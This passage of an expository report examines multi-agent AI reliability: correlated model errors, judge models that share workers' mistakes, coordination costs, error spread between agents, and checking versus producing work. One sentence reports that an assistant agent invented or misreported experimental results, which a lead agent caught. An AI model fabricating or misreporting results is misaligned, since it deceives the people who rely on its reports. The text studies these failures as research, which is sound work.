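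Different models often choose the same wrong answer too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, from 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. In the second, from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, models that were both wrong matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice.

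These percentages do not measure how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters just as much for a vote. When most workers are wrong, the right answer can still get the most votes if their wrong answers differ, but it may lose if they match.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard, after allowing for other similarities. Using different companies' models therefore removes only a small part of the agreement. More accurate models agreed more on their remaining errors, even across companies and designs. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. That study recorded which tests a model's program failed, whereas the leaderboard study recorded which wrong answer a model chose.

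Some of the agreement may be due to the questions. Many models choose the same wrong option when it is plausible, and the official answer is sometimes wrong. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models' answers to estimate how often two models would agree by chance on each question, which allowed for options that many models tend to choose. They then tried to predict which of 38 models would share more errors than this estimate. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' texts became when compressed together instead of separately, since texts with common patterns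 compress better together. They also corrected for how often each character occurred.

On ten separate benchmarks, pairs of models with less similar texts shared fewer errors. Average excess agreement (0 is chance and 1 is the maximum) fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning alone hardly predicted shared errors. The method could help developers choose models for a vote before they have test results, but the association is weak (a rank correlation of −0.22 after allowing for capability and meaning). Tieman and Markou did not test whether votes among the models it selects are more reliable.

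### Judges that share the worker's mistakes

Correlation also affects a model that judges another's work. Suppose a worker and a judge each answer 1,000 questions with four options, and each gets 200 wrong. The judge accepts the worker's answer if both chose the same option. In the first column below, their errors are independent. In the second, the judge is wrong on 120 of the 200 questions that the worker gets wrong, and it chooses the same wrong option as the worker on 60% of those 120.

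| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 13 of 200 | 72 of 200 |
| Right answers rejected | 160 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 2% | 9% |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns, but shared errors make it a worse filter. It may seem easier to work with because it rejects less of the correct work. In the second column it accepts 79% of the answers, almost the same as the worker's true accuracy of 80%, so a developer who looked only at the overall acceptance rate would have no reason to suspect a problem.

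When Kim, Garg and colleagues used the best model from each company as a judge, the judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated that of stronger ones. The researchers recommend calibrating each pairing of model and judge on questions with known answers.

### When the specification is wrong

Using different models and methods cannot correct a mistake in the instructions they all receive. If the refund specification left out the tax, the vote to refund $50 for the jacket would be unanimous.

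One remedy is to have two people write specifications separately and compare them before any programming starts. Knight and Leveson report that Ramamoorthy and colleagues did this in a formal language and checked mathematically whether the two specifications were consistent. Kelly and Avižienis used three specifications in different languages, but one person wrote them all, so the same misunderstanding could easily have appeared in each.

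Several versions of a program can help find an ambiguity in the specification if they interpret it differently. The anti-missile specification left open which of two related angles a program should compare with a limit. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the specification required comparisons with limited precision. As a result, some of the agents' versions disagreed with the reference program near the limit. Ron and colleagues propose using correlated failures to find and clarify such passages automatically.

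Detecting an error in redundant programs requires either a disagreement between their outputs or an independent source of correct results. If every version of a refund program pays $50 for a $55 purchase, someone has to compare the refund with the customer's receipt to find the error.

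## What coordination between agents costs

The cost formulas so far count attempts, checks and votes, but not the work of handoffs. Workers also have to write messages, read what others have written and work out what a summary left out. This extra work is called *coordination overhead*.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a simple formula for it. One agent that does *k* steps spends *k* times the cost of a step. If different agents do the steps, each of the *h* handoffs adds the cost of a message and the cost of reconstructing what the message omits:

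total = *k* × step + *h* × (message + reconstruction).

In Banu's example, a planner, a debugger and a programmer fix a bug together. Each of the three steps takes 100 tokens, and each of the two handoffs adds 25 for the message and 20 for reconstruction. The team uses 300 + 2 × 45 = 390 tokens, 30% more than the 300 a single agent would use.

Reconstruction would be unnecessary if every worker read all the earlier work. But if each worker writes 1,000 tokens, ten workers would have to read 45,000 tokens in total, and a hundred would have to read almost five million. Summaries reduce the amount of reading but lose information.

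### An exception lost over two handoffs

Suppose a clinic wants to delete appointment records older than eight years, except those of patients who were children at the time. The first worker reads the request and writes a plan that mentions the eight-year limit but not the exception. The second writes a program from the plan and reports, truthfully, that it does everything the plan requires. The third reads this report and schedules the program to run every night.

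A single agent might also have overlooked the exception, but the request would still have been in its context when it tested the program. The third worker cannot recover the exception from the report, however carefully it reads. This is an example of the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory that Banu's argument relies on. Processing a message cannot add information about its source.

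The third worker could still find the exception in the original request, so it helps to pass the request along with every summary. If the request is 500 tokens long, a hundred workers would read 50,000 tokens in total, a hundredth of what reading the full history would take.

Even good summaries lose a lot of information over many handoffs. If a request has ten requirements and each summary has a 98% chance of keeping each one, all ten survive one handoff 82% of the time, two handoffs 67%, and ten handoffs 13%.

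### Teams and single agents on six benchmarks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests when a team of agents does better than one. The April 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and one of five architectures. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All configurations had the same tools and instructions and were meant to have the same computing budget.

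In the first architecture, a single agent does everything. The other four use teams, usually with three working agents:

- *Independent* agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without a vote.
- *Decentralised* agents debate with each other over several rounds.
- *Centralised* agents receive work from an orchestrator, another agent that also checks and combines their results.
- *Hybrid* teams have an orchestrator, but the agents can also send each other messages.

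The table gives average success rates across models:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
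| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

In relative terms, the results ranged from a gain of 80.8% on financial analysis to a loss of 70.0% on planning, and the average change was close to zero.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger, another the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. In the planning benchmark, by contrast, an agent has to craft objects in a fixed order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and the crafting to another, and had a third check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

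The teams also took many more turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response:

| Architecture | Turns per task | Overhead | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | none | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

The hybrid teams took six times as many turns as a single agent and did slightly worse. They also had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

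### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents lowers performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible, because a better single agent leaves less room for improvement, while the coordination overhead remains. But two of the six benchmarks don't fit this rule well. On office tasks, the single agent succeeded 63% of the time, and a decentralised team did better. On command-line tasks, the single agent succeeded 34% of the time, and three of the four kinds of team did worse.

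The threshold comes from a regression, an equation fitted to all 260 results. One term gives the effect of adding agents, and another reduces this effect as the single agent's score rises. The threshold is the score at which the two terms cancel out. The estimate for the first term is 0.040, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be well above or below 45%. The second term was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The single agent's score itself remained significant, but this mainly means teams do well on tasks where single agents do well.

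Results for individual models seem to support the rule. On software repair, GPT-5 nano rose from 5% alone to 35% in a centralised team, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% to 50%. However, each score comes from only 20 tasks, and chance alone would produce some of this pattern because unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by less extreme ones.

The regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it predicts about 37% of the variation in results left out of the fitting. A simpler equation using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. Together, the coordination measures therefore add about one percentage point, far less than the standard deviation of 17 points between different parts of the data.

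The held-out results came from the same six benchmarks, so the R² is little evidence of how well the equation works on other kinds of task. The equation correctly picked the best architecture for 87% of the held-out configurations. But when the researchers tried it on three newer models doing web research, it wrongly predicted for each one that a hybrid team would do best. The study supports a general preference for teams on divisible work and single agents on sequential work, but its equation cannot reliably predict how a team will do on a new task.

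### What 17-fold error amplification means

The study's most quoted figures are that teams amplify errors 17.2-fold without central checking and 4.4-fold with it. These cannot be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed 53% of the time, so a team that always failed would fail only 1.9 times as often.

The figures describe *trace-level* amplification. A trace is the record of what the agents wrote and did during a run, and Kim and colleagues analysed its tokens to estimate how far errors spread between agents. If one agent misreads a price and the others repeat the mistake in ten messages, the trace contains many errors. But the team gives at most one wrong answer, or none if the orchestrator notices the mistake.

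The right-hand column below follows from the average success rates:

| Architecture | Trace-level amplification | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 1.01 |

An earlier version of the paper defined amplification as the ratio of failure rates, which probably explains much of the confusion. Banu, who used that definition, warned against putting the figures into a simple model of errors. In Banu's own model, any worker's mistake spoils the result, so three workers who each have a 10% error rate fail 27% of the time, or 2.7 times as often as one. A reviewer who catches half of the mistakes reduces the failure rate to 14%. Amplification in this model can never exceed the number of workers, so three workers could not reach 17.2.

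In the study, decentralised, centralised and hybrid teams made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. In the regression, trace-level amplification by itself had no significant effect on success. Centralised teams succeeded more often than independent ones (46% against 37%), so central checking may well help, but centralised teams also divided the work differently and took more than twice as many turns.

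### How an error spreads through a team

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model an error in a team much like an infection. Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* currently relies on a particular false claim. In each round, an agent that relies on it drops it with probability *δ*. An agent that doesn't may adopt it from any agent *j* whose messages it reads, with probability *β* if *j* relies on it. The new probability is

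*s*ᵢ′ = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ)(1 − ∏(1 − *βs*ⱼ)),

where the product covers all the agents that *i* reads.

While the claim is still rare, the last factor is approximately *β* times the sum of the *s*ⱼ. If every agent reads *d* others, the expected number of agents relying on the claim is multiplied by about 1 − *δ* + *βd* in each round, so the error spreads if transmission (*βd*) is greater than correction (*δ*). If four agents all read each other and *β* is 10%, the error spreads unless agents drop it at least 30% of the time. For uneven networks, *d* becomes the *spectral radius*, a number calculated from the pattern of connections.

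The rule never predicts growth in a strictly one-way chain, because no message returns to an earlier worker and the spectral radius is therefore zero. But an error can still reach the end of the chain. If each worker has a 92% chance of adopting it from the previous one, it survives ten handoffs 43% of the time.

To test the model, the researchers gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a data source and recorded how many agents came to rely on it. They fitted *β* and *δ* to the results for four network shapes:

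| Network | *β* | *δ* | Agents relying on the error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with one agent at the centre | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layers in sequence | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with messages within each layer | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Mesh, with agents messaging each other directly | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves followed the observed spread closely. Correction was close to zero in every network, even though some of the teams included reviewers. But the notice was in the first agent's instructions, so the agents had little reason to doubt it. They might correct an ordinary mistake more often.

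How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two star-shaped systems, an error planted at the centre reached every agent, while one planted at an outer agent reached 10% of agents in one system and 16% in the other.

As a countermeasure, Xie and colleagues placed a program between the agents that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It returns contradictions to the sender with the evidence. Depending on the setting, it labels uncertain claims, checks only those from central agents, or checks them all. The table gives averages from tests with planted errors:

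| Protection | Results free of the error | Tokens per usable correct result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,700 | 92 s |
| Program labels uncertain claims | 89% | 21,200 | 150 s |
| Program checks those from central agents | 93% | 30,800 | 180 s |
| Program checks all uncertain claims | 94% | 57,600 | 218 s |

Checking every uncertain claim used almost twice as many tokens as checking only those from central agents, and improved the result by one percentage point. Detection without blocking barely helped. When the researchers removed the program's ability to block or return messages, only 3% of results were free of the error, compared with 2% with no protection, and the runs used almost five times as many tokens.

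The program checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built for the purpose. New engineering or research work may have no such reference for the most important claims.

### Whether a fixed budget is a fair test

A team of agents that beats a single agent may do so because it uses more computation, and giving both the same budget rules out this explanation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses the data processing inequality to argue that a single agent makes better use of a fixed budget, provided it uses its context perfectly. In the paper's tests on questions that require combining several facts, single agents matched or beat teams with the same number of thinking tokens.

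*PACE* (2026), a review of such comparisons, reports an average loss of 4.2 percentage points for teams over 18 comparisons. These 18 appear to be Kim and colleagues' centralised results on software repair and command-line tasks, so they add no independent confirmation. But the review also reports that two multi-agent methods beat repeated sampling with a majority vote by 1.3 and 2.7 points at similar computing budgets.

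It is unclear how equal the budgets in Kim and colleagues' study were. The paper reports an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every architecture, but its settings allow a single agent 10 iterations, three debating agents 27 in total, and the agents in a centralised team up to 45. It also reports that centralised teams had a third as many successes per token as single agents, although their success rates were nearly equal. That would be impossible if both had used the same number of tokens.

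If the teams did have more computation, that may explain some of their gain on financial analysis. On average, three attempts by a single agent take about 22 turns, fewer than the 28 of one centralised run. If the attempts were independent and a perfect verifier picked out any correct answer, the single agent would succeed 72% of the time, compared with the team's 63%. The true figure would be lower because real attempts tend to fail on the same tasks, but a developer should still compare a team with a single agent given retries before choosing the team.

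Comparisons at equal token budgets also leave out time. In another of Banu's examples, three agents each spend eight minutes on a separate part of a supplier assessment, and coordination takes two minutes. The team finishes in 10 minutes instead of 24, even though it does more work in total. A developer may also accept some overhead for safety reasons, because dividing the work lets someone judge each step separately.

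The tasks in these comparisons are short, which favours single agents. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of its context. This is more likely in a project lasting weeks than in one of seven turns. An agent whose context fills up has to discard part of its history or continue from a summary, so it loses information as it would in a handoff to another agent.

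## Checking compared with producing in engineering and research

To factor 8,051 by hand, you can divide it by one prime number after another until one leaves no remainder, which takes 23 divisions. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication.

This difference between producing work and judging it is called the *generation–verification gap*, a term with two senses. In the effort sense, the gap is the effort of producing a correct piece of work divided by the effort of checking it. For factoring 8,051, it is 23 to 1 if a division takes as much effort as a multiplication. In the accuracy sense, the gap is how much better a system does when it picks among several of its own candidates than when it produces only one. If its average candidate scores *A* and its pick scores *B*, the gap is *B* − *A*, which can't exceed the best candidate's score minus *A*.

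Checking an answer can take much less work than producing one without being any more accurate. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time and makes ten independent attempts. At least one is right 89% of the time, so a perfect check would raise the success rate to 89%. But if the model approves wrong answers as often as right ones, the answer it picks is still right only 20% of the time, even if checking takes no work.

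Multiplying the factors shows whether the factorisation is correct, because only a correct one gives 8,051. Most quick checks are less complete. In ten minutes, you can read a market report that took a week to write and confirm that the columns add up, but still not know whether the sales figures are from the right year.

### Choosing among ten long outputs

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy gap on five sets of office and coding tasks that require a report, a spreadsheet or a piece of code. Two models each attempted every task ten times. For each task, each model then chose one of its own ten attempts without seeing the reference answers or the grading criteria. The table gives average scores on the benchmarks' own scales.

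| How the model chose | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No choice (average attempt) | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Reading all ten and scoring them | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| The same, with access to the source files | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Best attempt, according to the grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

VeriHarness divides the checking between two separate sessions of the model. One traces disagreements between the attempts back to their sources, and the other looks for errors in what all the attempts agree on. In the paper's example, two attempts take a company's revenue from a draft report and give 100 million, while a third uses the final report and gives 120 million. All three give the figure in dollars, although it is in euros. Comparing the attempts can reveal the wrong amount but not the wrong currency.

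The gap was 4.1 points out of a possible 13.5 (30%) for Opus, and 28% for Flash. The upper limit is probably slightly too high, because language models grade many of the tasks and the highest of ten grades partly reflects luck. When VeriHarness could also correct the attempt it had chosen, the scores rose to 56.1 for Opus and 53.4 for Flash.

The gap in cost was much larger. The researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each. Choosing among ten attempts cost $3.92 per task with Opus and $1.44 with Flash, at most a tenth of what it cost to produce them, but it achieved less than a third of the possible improvement.

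Most of that improvement came from tasks where the attempts disagreed, on which VeriHarness gained 6.1 points, compared with 0.6 where they agreed. On a set of tasks from banking, law and consulting, 34% of the values on which all ten Opus attempts agreed were wrong. When VeriHarness examined a shared error and let it through, it had usually confirmed a correct intermediate result and missed a mistake in a later step. A worker and a judge built on the same model miss some of the same errors, and access to the source files did not prevent this.

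### What each kind of check covers

The four kinds of work below run from the most complete check to the least.

| Work | What the check covers | What can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Every step of the argument | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Compiled code with tests | Whether the program builds and gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and requirements nobody wrote down |
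| Design judged in review | Whether the design solves the right problem and fits the rest of the system, in a reviewer's opinion | Consequences the reviewer does not foresee or has no time to look for |
| Research claim | Whether the conclusion follows from the data, and whether the result repeats | Unrepresentative data, a wrong interpretation, or a prediction that fails years later |

For the last row, suppose researchers claim that a protein in the blood predicts a disease ten years before the first symptoms. A statistician can rerun their analysis in an afternoon, but testing the prediction on new patients takes ten years. Other projects may build on the claim in the meantime, and if it turns out to be wrong, they will all have to be rolled back.

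### Proofs with and without a machine check

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reports that the release included a 249-page manuscript and formal proofs in Lean, with no step left unproved. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so readers do not have to trust the model that wrote it. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model generated the arguments, while OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness.

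Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Suppose someone wants to prove a theorem about networks in which every point has at least three links, but the definition mistakenly also limits every point to two. No network fits this description, so any claim about "all such networks" is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Someone still has to compare the statement and its definitions with the original problem. This is usually far less work than checking the proof by hand, so checking still takes much less effort than producing the proof.

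OpenAI claims to have spent less than $2,000 on each solution. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, points out that it did not say how many other problems it spent money on without solving. That number affects the cost per solution, but not the reliability of the accepted proofs. Failed attempts would affect reliability if the check sometimes accepted wrong results. For example, if reviewers accept one wrong paper in ten, someone who submits 20 wrong papers has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

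OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems set by experts in specialised fields. The attempts had no machine check, and OpenAI warned that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Checking an attempt required following the whole argument, which few people were able to do.

Economic theory usually lacks machine checks too, because economists do not routinely write their models in a formal language. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 one open problem, designing payments that discourage grade inflation, and compared three ways of checking its work. In the first, the model wrote a proof under strict rules and checked it alone. In the second, OpenAI's Codex tried to refute each claim. In the third, a team of agents needed a reviewer's approval for every result.

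The first method produced the most polished text, but its result was the least verified. In the second, three false claims were withdrawn because of Codex's objections. In the third, the reviewer rejected a whole part of the project, which was meant to reward honest grading but scored graders on a number that did not depend on what they knew about their own students. None of the three methods produced the type of mechanism Koren had asked for, which may not exist. This is one example, and Koren warns that nobody has verified its mathematics, so the comparison shows that such errors occur but not how often.

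### Reviewers when output doubles

A test suite can run on every change, but reviewers have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of code changes per engineer. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21 a month to 44. The whole company produced 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

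The table applies the reported review rates to this growth, starting from 100 changes.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of changes that people commented on grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Most of the extra changes received either approval without comment or no human review. Over the same period, the share of changes that an AI reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

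He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the lost human reviews had caught little that tests and AI reviewers would miss. But the faults that only people catch may also be the slowest to appear, such as code that is hard to maintain, and the study could not measure these. The company also had many new projects and no limits on its AI budget, so an older company might get a different result.

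Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who answered the question, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent. Some 56% put more effort into checking that a change solved the right problem, while 15% disagreed. Passing tests does not settle these questions. One developer described an AI-written fix that solved its problem but would have damaged the way people view their email 99% of the time. The team noticed only after adding it to the product.

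The same developers had less time for reviewing. Asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, 47% said more often than before AI-assisted coding and 19% said less often. Most of those who used AI for reviewing thought it made their reviews better and faster. Yet they did not find it easier to keep up than other developers did, possibly because those with the most to review were the most likely to start using AI for it.

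Open-source projects show a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no signs of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

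The false-accept rate can therefore rise if the same reviewers have to approve twice as many changes, even though the formal review process stays the same.

### Two research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that has no test suite. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect that a table of data differs from the kind a prediction model was built for. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors then acted as conference reviewers and graded its paper.

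The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested good initial ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them too soon. In the project on tables, the agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such method could work, which Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called "a huge leap".

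The agents' checks had detected much of this. Each agent could send its draft to a reviewer, another session of the model that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised several of the human graders' objections, including Nguyen's. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign of a generation–verification gap in research. They also note that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. The accuracy of the agents' reviewer is unknown until someone also tests it on good papers.

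Even a reliable rejection did not help. The agents added qualifications and narrowed their claims, but never started again with a new approach. A worker whose program fails a test often learns which input caused the failure, whereas a worker told by a reviewer that the data are unrepresentative still has to come up with a better idea.

The study covered only two papers, too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The researchers repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and most of the same problems occurred. Several stronger models have appeared since, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

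### Thirty steps with a good check and a poor one

Small differences between checks add up over a chain. Suppose workers get 10% of steps wrong and can retry rejected steps without limit. The checks never reject correct work, and each attempt is independent of the others. The residual-error formula then gives:

| Errors the check misses | Accepted steps that are wrong | 30-step chain succeeds | Steps at 50% success |
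|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 94% | 312 |
| 40% | 4.3% | 27% | 16 |
| All (no check) | 10% | 4% | 7 |

The 2% might describe a good test suite and the 40% a reviewer judging research plans, but both figures are illustrative. With the same workers, the better check allows a chain about 20 times as long. To reach 94% with the worse check, the workers' error rate would have to fall from 10% of steps to 0.55%.

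The difference would be hard to see from inside the chain. The 30 steps take an average of 33 attempts with the better check and 32 with the poorer one, so the chain with the poorer check looks slightly more efficient even though it usually fails.

### Cheap checks in research and missing ones in engineering

This contrast may understate how easily research can be checked. Researchers can repeat an experiment, test a claim on data they set aside beforehand, or run a simulation. The protein study might not need ten years if a hospital has kept old blood samples and knows which patients later fell ill. Engineers also often have requirements that no test captures, as the email fix shows. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

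Kirgis and colleagues' experiment supports part of this objection, because checks that took little effort caught errors. In the project on tables, repeating the analysis with a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. In five cases, an assistant agent invented or misreported results, and the agent in charge caught it every time.

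However, they caught errors in carrying out the research, while the graders objected mainly to the choice of data and the conclusions drawn from it. Repeating an experiment with the same hand-picked examples gives the same misleading answer. Held-out data from an artificial dataset are just as artificial, and a simulation shows what follows from its assumptions without showing whether they are true. Stored blood samples are a stronger test if they come from a different hospital, because they might then show that the protein predicts disease only in the first hospital's patients.

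Expert judgement has to cover the rest, and it is inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments from 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures measure disagreement, so the rate at which reviewers accept wrong papers could be higher or lower.

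Both fields include some steps that are well checked and some that are poorly checked, so it is more useful to compare kinds of steps than to compare the fields. A 30-step project in which 24 steps have the better check from the table and six have the poorer one succeeds 73% of the time. Making the check on the 24 steps perfect would raise this only to 77%, while halving the share of errors missed at the other six would raise it to 83%. A research project probably has more of these poorly checked steps than a typical software project. They also tend to come early, when someone chooses the question and the data, so an error there can spoil everything that follows.

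Research checks are also harder to evaluate than engineering checks. Within a day, a developer can plant bugs in a program and count how many the tests catch. Measuring how often reviewers accept false research claims requires claims whose truth is known. For many claims, that means waiting years or using old ones that the model may have read about in training.
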